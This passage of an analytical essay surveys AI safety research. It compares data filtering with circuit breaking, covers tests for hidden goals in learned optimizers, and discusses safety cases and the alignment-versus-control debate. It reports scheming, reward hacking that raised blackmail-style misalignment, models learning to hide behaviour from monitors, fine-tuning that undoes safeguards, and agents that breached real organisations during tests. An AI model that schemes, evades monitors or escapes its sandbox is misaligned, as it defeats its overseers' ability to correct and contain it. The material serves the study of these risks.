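*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between a restriction applied during training and one added afterwards. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version passed flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier to keep harmless biology texts. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that training required.

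The later measure was *circuit breaking*. Developers first train a model on everything, then train it further so that harmful text scrambles its internal activations while harmless text leaves them unchanged. This also counts as prevention under the definition used here, because it changes the weights. The experiment therefore compares keeping a network from learning something with trying to remove it afterwards, and doesn't test a limit on outputs.

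O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on relatively harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first corrected a weakness in the standard test, where choosing the longest of four answers was right 46 percent of the time. On the improved tests, filtering and circuit breaking did about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. On questions where the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Neither measure noticeably reduced unrelated abilities.

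The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models largely resisted learning the material through up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the later safeguards. Circuit breaking quickly failed even when the researchers used ordinary encyclopedia articles for the additional training. These articles did not weaken the effect of filtering, presumably because the filtered models had no hidden knowledge to bring back. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not much training and that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

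The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone gave it to them. The test used 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract came with the question. Models with circuit breaking often failed even with the abstract, which contained the answer, so the two measures complement each other. No combination of the two withstood further training followed by questions with the abstracts attached.

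A filtered model with a search tool may therefore regain much of what the filter removed. In this case, prevention works only if developers also limit what the model can access. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running its own model could give it access to a database of sensitive biology when it works for trusted users, and withhold the database from everyone else. A company that publishes the weights can't impose such a limit.

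Filtering also seems to work only for some targets. Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and harmful text, and their model was sometimes easier to provoke into bad behavior than one trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the result depends on what developers want to remove. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of the documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work out the facts. A *propensity*, such as a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests, doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model may even need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their own experiments cover one field of knowledge, relatively weak models without chat training, and mostly multiple-choice questions.

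### Do the results carry over to learned optimizers?

These researchers knew which loopholes to close, which direction in the activations corresponded to a trait, or which terms marked a dangerous document. A general ability to search has no obvious target of this kind. In the bit-budget model, the pressure to search comes from the variety of the task, not from a particular set of documents, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that search can arise even when a network only learns to predict the next word. Developers could remove every chess manual and project plan from a language model's data without removing this pressure, and the Sokoban network learned to plan without training on any text.

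That network also solved far fewer levels after researchers erased its stored paths, so removing search can hurt performance. Preventative steering, by contrast, hardly changed MMLU accuracy, and filtering biology texts left unrelated abilities intact. These results come from very different tests, and a Sokoban network trained without the channels for storing paths might have learned another way to play. Still, the Sokoban network relied heavily on planning to do its task well, whereas a chatbot doesn't need to flatter users to do its job.

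*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the same trade-off for reinforcement learning in general. Developers can reduce the risk from a badly chosen reward by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself or by ending its training early, but both measures also reduce how useful the model can become.

Developers who want to keep the ability to search could try to control the search's objective. A learned objective resembles a propensity more than a body of facts, so the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is little evidence that filtering would control it. MONA is more relevant, because it leaves a network free to plan and changes which results earn reward. But the evidence for MONA comes from two-step tasks with language models and from a toy grid, and it covers only hacks that the researchers already understood.

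The reward-hacking experiments also give a reason for caution about this approach. Training rewarded Jose and Stastny's models for passing programming tests. It never rewarded the behavior that the misalignment tests measure, such as blackmail, yet the average misalignment score rose. A goal can thus appear as a side effect of rewarding something else. Bengio and colleagues raise the same possibility for an inner optimizer in their own design, although training in that design has no loopholes like those in the programming tasks.

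LawZero argues that developers can't reliably suppress a drive once training has built it deeply into a model, so they should build systems that never acquire it. The failure of circuit breaking supports this argument with respect to knowledge, but the evidence on behavior is less consistent. MONA training removed an established habit of cheating about as quickly as it taught a new agent to behave, though the agent was tiny and the researchers used an ideal approval signal. Both cases involve changes to the weights, so neither tests limits that work regardless of what is in the weights, such as a short list of permitted answers.

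Small planning networks would suit the missing comparison. Researchers could train a Sokoban player to pursue a second, harmful goal, such as blocking a particular square whenever it can. They could then have a trusted program screen its moves and compare this system with a network that has too little recurrence to plan far ahead. Both systems would have to solve the same share of levels. Otherwise the weaker player might seem safer only because it achieves less of everything, including harm.

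## Checking whether either measure has worked

To show that prevention has worked, developers have to show that billions of weights contain no learned optimizer. Limits are easier to check because they apply to an interface that people built. Developers can list its channels, inspect each one and try to send a forbidden message through it. Some of the evidence for prevention is just as easy to inspect. Auditors can read the training code to see whether it rewards consequences, and they can calculate a bound on a network's depth before training starts. But these checks cover only the conditions under which a network forms, so someone still has to test the trained network to find out what formed.

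### A measure of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. The tester picks a decision that the system makes and an outcome it might be aiming for. For every level of success the system could have, the tester then constructs the most random policy that achieves this level on average, so that the policy assumes nothing beyond the goal. The score is the accuracy of whichever of these policies π′ best predicts the system's real decisions, minus the accuracy of a blind guess. For a single decision D with n options,

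score = max over π′ of E[ ln π′(D | situation) − ln(1/n) ].

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A blind guess gets ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure doesn't distinguish between pursuing an outcome and avoiding it.

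If the tester doesn't know the goal, an algorithm searches many possible goals for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid world with agents that played optimally, and enlarged the target area from one test to the next. The score for the official goal fell, because more policies reach a large target by luck, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agents always headed for the nearest target squares. When the class of possible goals is complicated, the algorithm may not find the best one. Its result is therefore only a lower bound, so a high score is evidence of a goal, but a low score may mean that the search missed it.

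The first of two theorems relevant to the bank forecaster states that a system scores zero for any outcome its decisions can't affect. Forecasts can't change what happened in past decades, so a forecaster tested on those records scores zero for trying to make banks fail, whatever goals it has. To detect such a goal, the tester has to let the forecasts have effects, at least in a simulation.

The second theorem makes distant goals easier to detect. If a forecast is connected to the bank's survival next year only through this week's withdrawals and accounts, the forecaster must score at least as high for those as for survival, so the tester doesn't have to wait a year.

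The result depends heavily on which outcomes the tester considers. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those responses, so a tester would learn little from scoring a language model on its own text. If the tester leaves out the outcome the system aims at, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a system may have goals even when the test finds no evidence of them.

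An agent's behavior in one environment also does not reliably predict its behavior in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an observer can predict what an agent will do in a new environment from its past behavior alone. The paper assumes that a model of the world guides the agent, which is the case that matters most for a learned optimizer.

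### Testing language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model applies to a goal that someone gives it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a slightly inaccurate measuring tool. To estimate full ability, the researchers tested how accurately the model measures a block when this is its only task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose choosing blocks at random would give a height of 15 centimeters on average, and full ability would give 17. A model that manages 16 then scores 0.5.

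In tests in March and April 2025, most of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower. Encouragement in the instructions helped somewhat. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model.

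Everitt and colleagues tested only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt, whereas a developer needs to rule out hidden goals. They point out that training may have given the models competing goals, such as finishing quickly. A network with a hidden goal would score low if it neglected its task for that goal, and high if it did the task well as a means to that goal, so its score would not reveal the hidden goal.

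*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioral tests with probes of a model's activations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a complete map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. It usually succeeded, though less often on large grids with many walls. One version of the grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went toward it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small and harmless case in which training led a model to pursue something its instructions did not ask for.

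The probes recovered a blurred map of the grid from the activations. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. A tester who saw only the behavior might have taken these moves as signs of a weak goal, but the cause may have been the model's inaccurate map. The probes also recovered parts of the model's plans. Before the model began reasoning in writing, a probe correctly predicted its first five moves in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses.

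It is less clear whether the model uses this information in the form that the probes read. Researchers redirected the Sokoban network by altering its stored routes, but similar changes to single layers of GPT-OSS-20B had no effect. The model chose different moves only when Arghal and colleagues altered all layers at once at certain positions in the text. They describe the causal link as an open problem.

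*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It argues that behavioral tests and probes both assume goals can be listed and specified well enough to look for, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is a serious problem for a developer who promises that a network has no goals at all. It matters less for a narrower promise, such as that the forecaster doesn't steer banks toward failure, because the tester then knows what to look for.

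### What a negative result is worth

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, could in principle do better than behavioral tests, because a goal that never shows in behavior may still leave traces in the activations. But researchers can easily miss what is there. In the study by Arghal and colleagues, the best probe correctly identified 75.7 percent of squares on 11 by 11 grids, while a simpler, linear probe identified only 39.1 percent. Anyone using only the linear probe would have underestimated how much the model represented. Taufeeque and colleagues first doubted that the Sokoban network searched at all, then changed their minds after analyzing its weights.

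Interpretability can more easily rule out specific claims. If researchers remove a component and the network still behaves as before, the behavior doesn't require that component, though another part of the network may serve the same function. A complete account of how a network turns inputs into outputs would rule out much more, but nobody has one for a large language model.

The value of a negative result depends on how often the test detects an optimizer when one is present. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a network contains a harmful optimizer, and uses a test that never raises a false alarm. If the test detects 90 percent of such optimizers, a negative result lowers the probability to about 1.1 percent. If it detects only 20 percent, the probability falls only to about 8.2 percent.

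Developers can measure a test's detection rate by training networks to have a known hidden goal and counting how many the test identifies. The rate might be much lower for optimizers that arise on their own, because they could represent their goals differently.

### Sampling networks with the same loss

The Scientist AI's safety theorem avoids the question of what is inside any single network. It depends instead on how rare dangerous Predictors are among networks with nearly the same loss, and on how much training increases their share. Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the claim of rarity:

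- Generate many networks with random initial weights and record their losses.
- Train many networks independently and record which loss bands they end up in.
- Search for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands, above all the bands where trained networks accumulate. The search can use adversarial methods that look specifically for harmful behavior.

If the search turns up many dangerous Predictors in one band, the claim that they are rare there is false. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can refute the claim but can't certify it alone. Certifying it would also require a structural argument or a sampling method with known biases. They suggest borrowing the methods statistical physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy level. Another candidate is gradient descent with added noise, which keeps moving among networks instead of settling on one.

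Finding no dangerous networks in a sample is weak evidence of safety. Suppose testers sample 10,000 networks fairly from a band and find no dangerous one. At 95 percent confidence, they can conclude only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 are dangerous. If training can multiply this share by 1,000, the theorem's bound on the probability of a dangerous Predictor is 0.3, even if no other band is worse. The structural argument would have to show that the actual probability is low enough to accept.

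Fair sampling is difficult. Random weights almost never produce a network that predicts well, so testers can't fill the low-loss bands by drawing networks at random. If they use training instead, they sample the networks that training tends to produce, but the theorem measures rarity under the distribution before training. An adversarial search is biased toward dangerous networks because it is meant to find them. Finding a hundred proves that they exist, but to refute a claim about their share, testers also need to know how strongly the search was biased toward them.

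The testers must also decide which networks count as dangerous. They can't compute the exact posterior that the formal definition uses, so they would need a substitute, such as harm in a simulated deployment. They could then miss any danger that the simulation leaves out.

Bengio and colleagues describe a second test for whether training could concentrate on dangerous networks by accident. Testers compare networks from the same loss band and check whether features that affect training, such as gradient size, predict which networks are dangerous. This test would be useful even without a fair sample of the whole band, but it also requires examples of dangerous networks, or stand-ins for them.

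Testers can check more directly what the Predictor's answers mean. They could ask for the probability that deposits are safe and the probability that the bank's chief executive would say so, then see whether the two differ where they should. They could also rephrase or translate the question to see whether the answer changes. Failing these tests would mean that the Predictor imitates people's statements, but passing them wouldn't rule out a hidden aim that affects only a few critical questions.

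### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers argue that no amount of testing could be enough, because a perfect safety checker is mathematically impossible. For any program P, one can build a system that runs P without showing its output, then publishes a forecast that starts a bank run. This system does harm if and only if P eventually finishes. A checker that could decide whether any given system does harm could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

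In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply this kind of reasoning to limitation. They assume that a superintelligence contains a program that includes every program a universal computer can run, and that this program's input may be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would require simulating such a program, which they consider infeasible in theory and in practice.

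*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about checking a finished model, using Rice's theorem. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. If alignment is such a property, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible AI model whether it is aligned.

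Melo and colleagues also suggest that developers can get around the problem by building systems only from a finite set of operations that they have proven to be aligned. Developers would then know from how they built each system that it is aligned, and wouldn't need to examine an arbitrary model afterwards. Melo and colleagues conclude that the architecture should guarantee alignment.

This is an argument for prevention, but suitable operations are hard to find. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which are harmless individually but together can compute almost anything, including a plan to start a bank run. The proof would have to cover combinations of operations, and nobody has such a proof for a network as capable as a modern language model.

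The impossibility results rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular network. For example, if the forecaster's last step replaces any number above 0.9 with 0.9, anyone can prove that it will never publish 0.95, without knowing what the rest of the network does.

A network with fixed weights is also much more limited than an arbitrary program. It produces each output in a fixed number of steps, accepts inputs only up to some maximum length and stores its numbers with limited precision. The question of what it outputs is therefore decidable, since a tester could in principle run it on every possible input and record the results, but this would take far too long. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens allows about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ different inputs of ten tokens, and a tester who tried a billion billion of them every second would need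 about 5 × 10²⁸ years. For one bounded network, then, the obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires, and a proof that covers many inputs at once can reduce it.

An agent that calls the network repeatedly and can keep adding to an external memory is closer to an unrestricted program. Melo and colleagues propose requiring every AI model to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. A fixed cap on steps and memory would make the agent's behavior decidable in principle too, but there would be even more cases to check.

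Even a complete list of outputs would not show whether the network is safe, because a forecast's effect depends on the depositors who read it. The same problem applies to a limit on outputs, but Turing's result does not prevent developers from checking that limit, because they can count the messages a channel allows without predicting what the program behind it will do.

### Checking an interface

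Auditors can start checking an interface by listing everything the system can read, write or call. For the bank forecaster, the list might contain one database of bank records and one number sent to a regulator each day. The auditors can then inspect the network settings, try to reach an outside address from the forecaster's computer, and compare a month of outgoing traffic with the 30 numbers it should contain. They can repeat these checks after every software update.

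However, claiming that the list is complete also means claiming that no other connections exist. The forecaster might write error messages to a log that another program copies to a shared server, or the computer might be able to contact a public website to download updates. The auditors have an easier task than someone searching the weights, because people designed these systems and usually documented them, but the auditors can still overlook a connection. A correct list can also become wrong a week later if an engineer changes a setting.

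In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which their test environments failed to contain the models. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

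These cases show that even expert companies can be wrong about what their systems can reach. They do not show that a hidden optimizer was responsible, because the companies were running agents, and an agent can cause a breach by pursuing its assigned task against the wrong target or by means nobody intended. A developer who suspected a hidden goal would need other evidence, for example that a model kept working toward the same outside result when its assigned tasks were unrelated to it.

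The failures weaken any safety argument that assumes the system can act only through its interface. Suppose a developer has shown that a 20-bit channel keeps the risk of harm below one in a thousand, but there is a 2 percent chance that the system has some other, unlimited connection. The bound applies only in the other 98 percent of cases, so the overall risk could be as high as about 2.1 percent. Narrowing the channel further would hardly help, so the developer should instead look for any other connection.

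Auditors can test whether the constraints hold by having people or other AI systems try to get out. If a team of testers tries for a month and fails, that is good evidence that attackers with similar skill and time would also fail. It is weaker evidence that the constraints would hold against an optimizer that is more capable than the testers or can keep trying for years. Physical separation is easier to check, because a computer with no network hardware can't open a network connection, however capable the program on it is. Auditors would still have to examine what people carry in and out.

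## The parallel with alignment and control

A developer who can't certify the weights or be sure of every connection has good reason to use both prevention and limitation. AI companies already combine two similar approaches, called *alignment* and *control*. Alignment aims for a system without harmful goals, while control aims to keep people safe even if the system has them.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version as two lines of defense. In the first, developers improve their ability to judge the model's answers, then use those judgments to train the model to pursue the goal they intend. In case this fails, the second treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for a competitor. Developers restrict what it can access, keep logs and have other systems monitor it. Shah and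 colleagues expect to restrict an AI system more precisely than a human employee, because it will usually have a more specialized job and so need fewer affordances.

### Types of safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in several older industries write them routinely, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

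Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four types, which they explain with a robber who doesn't steal a diamond. In an *inability* argument, the robber is an infant. In a *control* argument, he is in jail. In a *trustworthiness* argument, he could take the diamond but doesn't steal. In a *deference* argument, the head of the security service says the diamond is safe, and people have good reason to believe it. Shah and colleagues have a similar list, and the two fit together roughly as follows:

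| Clymer and colleagues | Closest type in Shah and colleagues | Example for the bank forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Inability | It can't work out which forecasts would start a run, even after training to do so |
| Control | Supervision | It could start a run, but a separate program withholds forecasts that might |
| Trustworthiness | Incentives or understanding | It could start a run, but it reports what the evidence supports |
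| Deference | – | A trusted AI adviser judges the forecaster safe |

An *incentives* argument is based on the training process, and an *understanding* argument is based on an analysis of the finished model. Shah and colleagues think developers are far from being able to make an understanding argument. They object to incentives arguments because training may reward the right behavior in every situation it covers without determining what the model does in other situations, as with the red doors in the maze.

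Clymer and colleagues add the problem of *black swans*, inputs so rare that tests miss them but common enough to come up in use. Suppose one query in a million makes the forecaster fail catastrophically. A test with 100,000 random queries has about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, but ten million real queries would trigger it about ten times.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four types of argument in order as AI systems become more powerful. Inability arguments are strong and fairly practical today, but they will stop working first. A system that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably also have some of the abilities a developer would need to rule out.

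### Where prevention and limitation fit

Limitation corresponds closely to control. Both take the weights as given. A control argument assumes that the system follows the most effective harmful strategy available to it, then shows that this strategy fails against the measures in place. The channel bound makes the same assumption.

The evidence usually differs, however. Shah and colleagues describe *control evaluations*, in which testers train or instruct the model to cause a harmless substitute for real harm and count how often it succeeds. The channel bound replaces this attack with a count of messages, but developers still need evidence about how harmful a random message is. Control also shares a weakness with the Guardrail. Shah and colleagues warn that a monitoring model may itself be misaligned and withhold what it detects.

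Prevention resembles alignment only in that both act on the inside of the system. Alignment aims to give the system good goals about the outside world, while prevention aims for it to have none. For example, an aligned system that forecasts bank failures might care about depositors and publish a probability of 0.2 when the evidence supports 0.4, because the lower figure would avert a run. A system with no goals about the outside world would publish 0.4.

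For alignment, developers must teach the system good goals that stay good as it becomes more powerful. With prevention, developers avoid this task, but whoever uses the system's answers still chooses the goals, including anyone who builds an agent on top of the Predictor. If the agent's goals are in ordinary code, people can at least read them, though the builder could still choose bad ones.

Consequence-invariant training most closely resembles the safety argument from incentives, so it faces the objection about unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues reply that they assess harm in their theorem under the same posterior that training aims for, so deployment doesn't introduce a new target. The remaining question is how closely the Predictor approximates that posterior, and developers can improve the approximation with more computation on the same data. This answer is partial because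 users will still ask questions that were not tried in training, and the answers to those depend on how the network generalizes.

Inability arguments don't belong to only one side of either pair. A limit on depth is a form of prevention, and it supports the claim that a network can't carry out a long hidden calculation. Further training doesn't weaken this claim as long as the architecture stays the same. Filtering out texts about biological threats also aims at inability, but Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. The filtered models don't meet this standard because they could use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. A developer would also have to argue that nobody will do so, which makes the argument one about control.

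The same tool can also serve either purpose. A monitor that blocks harmful outputs limits what a model can do. If developers train the model on the monitor's verdicts, they are using the monitor to try to prevent bad behavior, but Shah and colleagues warn that the model may then learn to hide the behavior rather than stop it.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

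According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training tasks so they don't reward cheating, and should keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitoring. They should also attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model saved during training, and have a system that automatically pauses a run before a misaligned action leads to harm.

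The first two measures act on what the network learns, so they count as prevention in a broad sense. They are much less ambitious than consequence-invariant training, because training still rewards the model for outcomes. They could make a harmful objective less likely, but they don't remove the general pressure to become good at achieving things. The other measures are limits, and some of them add substantial overhead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

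OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when a model's alignment is least certain. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as more people get access to the model. This order makes sense if testing establishes alignment along the way. If a learned optimizer formed during training and the tests missed it, the company would be loosening its strictest limits on a system that still needed them.

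The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the September guidelines would greatly improve on current practice but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to record an incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. If a learned optimizer is effectively constrained, blocked attempts might be the only visible sign that it exists.

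### The dispute over priority

Supporters of control argue that the first very powerful AI systems will be imperfect, and that developers can make them much safer without first solving alignment. This would give developers more time to learn how to align stronger systems, and the controlled systems could help.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that control addresses the wrong failures. Control is mainly a defense against *scheming*, in which an AI deliberately works against its developers while hiding it. Wentworth expects most of the danger to come later, from superintelligence. Early systems might never scheme and still fail at their most important task, working out how to align their successors. He expects them to produce "slop", research that looks fine at first but is wrong. Developers couldn't safely test this research by building a superintelligence,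 so they might believe they had solved the problem and go on to build one.

He also argues that we should expect slop because people's ratings have predictable biases when they can't easily verify an answer, and training on those ratings favors answers that exploit the biases. AI systems would then make real breakthroughs in fields where people can check the results but produce worthless work on alignment.

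Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research is robustly useful. He accepted Wentworth's description of control's limitations but saw no reason to give it less than about a fifth of safety research. He added that control also includes getting useful research out of a scheming system, and that it was never supposed to be a complete plan. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had argued against the other's central assumption. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

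One commenter compared the two approaches using hypothetical numbers. In the example, early systems have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and superintelligence has a 99 percent chance if people survive the early systems. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent. Spending an extra billion dollars on control lowers the first risk to 5 percent and raises overall survival to 0.95 percent. Spending the same amount on alignment lowers the second risk to 98 percent and raises overall survival to 1.8 percent. The commenter concluded that control and alignment were both worth billions.

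In this model, each billion roughly halves the odds of catastrophe at one stage, so the money always does more good at the riskier stage. The result therefore follows from the assumed risks, which the two sides dispute. The model also leaves out the main hope for control, that controlled systems will do research that makes the second stage safer. If that research also lowered the second risk to 98 percent, the billion spent on control would raise the chance of survival to 1.9 percent, slightly more than the billion spent on alignment.

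Other participants worried that control might hide the problem. If limits prevent small disasters, people may see no need for caution until a system can get around the limits. A partial reply is that controlled systems could also produce convincing evidence of danger, for example by helping with experiments on misaligned models. Another worry was that companies would use controlled systems to speed up work on superintelligence as much as safety research. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options.

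### Which arguments carry over to learned optimizers

The argument about buying time carries over well, because developers can restrict a network's outputs now, but a Predictor trained from random weights doesn't exist yet. Shah and colleagues reason similarly. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favor measures that fit current training over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready in time.

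Wentworth's objection applies to both prevention and limitation, though not equally. Limiting a forecaster's outputs doesn't make its forecasts correct, and an honest Predictor can also be mistaken. But the Scientist AI's training doesn't reward answers for pleasing the people who rate them, so it would remove one of the causes of slop that Wentworth identifies. MONA would not, because its overseer's approval is part of the reward.

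The worry about hiding the problem applies mainly to limitation. If a Guardrail stops every forecast that could start a bank run, the forecaster will look safe to the public. The developers could still learn that something is wrong if they keep and investigate the blocked forecasts. Prevention carries a related risk, because developers who keep adjusting the training until the warning signs disappear may remove only the signs and leave the problem in place.

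The objection about speeding up AI development doesn't favor either side. An honest Predictor that is good at science would be just as useful to people building more dangerous systems.

One commenter also called extracting work from large numbers of unwilling AI systems a potential moral horror. A supporter of control replied that the techniques he had in mind would trouble only someone who thinks it wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. Successful prevention would avoid this question, because a network without preferences would have no desires for control to frustrate.

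### How the guarantees change with capability

In a passage quoted in the discussion of Wentworth's post, control's own supporters write that they expect it to be impossible to keep "wildly superintelligent" systems safe without alignment or some other method that goes beyond external restrictions. Control works only while the gap in ability between the most capable system and its supervisors (people and weaker trusted AI systems) stays small enough.

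This applies to most limits on a learned optimizer, though not always in the same way. A monitor that catches 99 percent of harmful plans from one network might catch none from a more capable one. The channel bound doesn't weaken as capability grows. An optimizer that can't tell which messages are harmful is no more dangerous than random messages. Greater capability raises the actual risk from that level toward the bound, but not above it, provided the system has no other channel.

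Bengio and colleagues claim that their approach to prevention makes accuracy and safety dual properties of the same training process, because the constraints that make the Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. If so, a better-trained Predictor would be safer, whereas the classical worry is that a more capable system pursues its misaligned goals more effectively.

There is something to this claim. Suppose the loss is a weighted average of squared errors in log-odds, and a Predictor can cause a certain harm only if it is off by at least 2 on a set of critical questions with one millionth of the total weight. These errors alone contribute

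10⁻⁶ × 2² = 4 × 10⁻⁶

to the loss. Any Predictor with a lower loss than this can't cause the harm in this way. But at a loss of 0.01, the critical errors could make up as little as 0.04 percent of the total. Reducing the loss to 0.001 would make the forecasts much better without ruling out the dangerous Predictor. In this example, accuracy guarantees safety only once the loss is extremely low, or if training gives critical questions far more weight.

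The main theorem also gives a Predictor with very low loss the same guarantee as one with high loss, because its bound uses the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band. To show that safety rises with accuracy, the developers would have to use the refined bound and show that the share of dangerous networks shrinks as the loss falls, which nobody has measured.

### The combined risk

When developers use both approaches, the risk from a learned optimizer is a product:

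P(harm) = P(an optimizer forms) × P(harm | an optimizer forms).

Suppose prevention leaves a 5 percent chance that a harmful optimizer forms, and limits leave a 2 percent chance that such an optimizer does serious harm. The combined risk is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percent, which Clymer and colleagues use as an example of an acceptable threshold. But the 2 percent has to apply to the optimizers that get past prevention. If those are also the hardest to limit, and have a 50 percent chance of doing serious harm, the risk is 2.5 percent, 25 times as high.

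A developer could easily use the wrong figure. The 2 percent would probably come from a control evaluation, in which testers train a model to misbehave, bypassing any prevention, and see how often it succeeds.

Selection alone can also make prevention look better than it is. In this invented example, crude optimizers are common but easy to contain, while subtle ones are rare and more dangerous. Preventive measures remove nearly all the crude ones and none of the subtle ones.

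| | Crude optimizers | Subtle optimizers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of forming without prevention | 36% | 4% | 40% |
| Chance of forming with prevention | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Chance of harm if one forms | 1% | 11% | – |
| Risk without prevention | 0.36% | 0.44% | 0.80% |
| Risk with prevention | 0.01% | 0.44% | 0.45% |

Without prevention, the average optimizer has a 2 percent chance of causing harm. Prevention makes optimizers eight times less common but cuts the total risk by less than half, because the average chance of harm among those that still form rises to 9 percent. A developer who multiplied the new 5 percent frequency of optimizers by the old 2 percent average would estimate the risk at 0.1 percent, less than a quarter of the true 0.45 percent.

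Removing optimizers can't increase the risk, however. If 2 percent were the true average without prevention, the risk would be at most 2 percent even if every training run produced an optimizer. A risk of 2.5 percent would need another explanation. The optimizers in the control evaluation might have been much easier to contain than those that form on their own, or the attempt at prevention might have changed the surviving optimizers, for example by teaching them to hide.

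Measures that help prevent optimizers from forming, such as limiting a network's depth, memory or knowledge, may also make any that do form less capable and so easier to contain. If an optimizer had a 5 percent chance of forming, and its chance of then causing harm fell to 0.5 percent, the combined risk would be only 0.025 percent.

Developers who repeatedly test and retrain a network until it passes are more likely to end up with learned optimizers that their tests can't detect. If they then use the same tests to monitor the finished network, the monitoring will miss those optimizers too. They can make this less likely by keeping some monitors out of training and never using them to choose between versions of the network.
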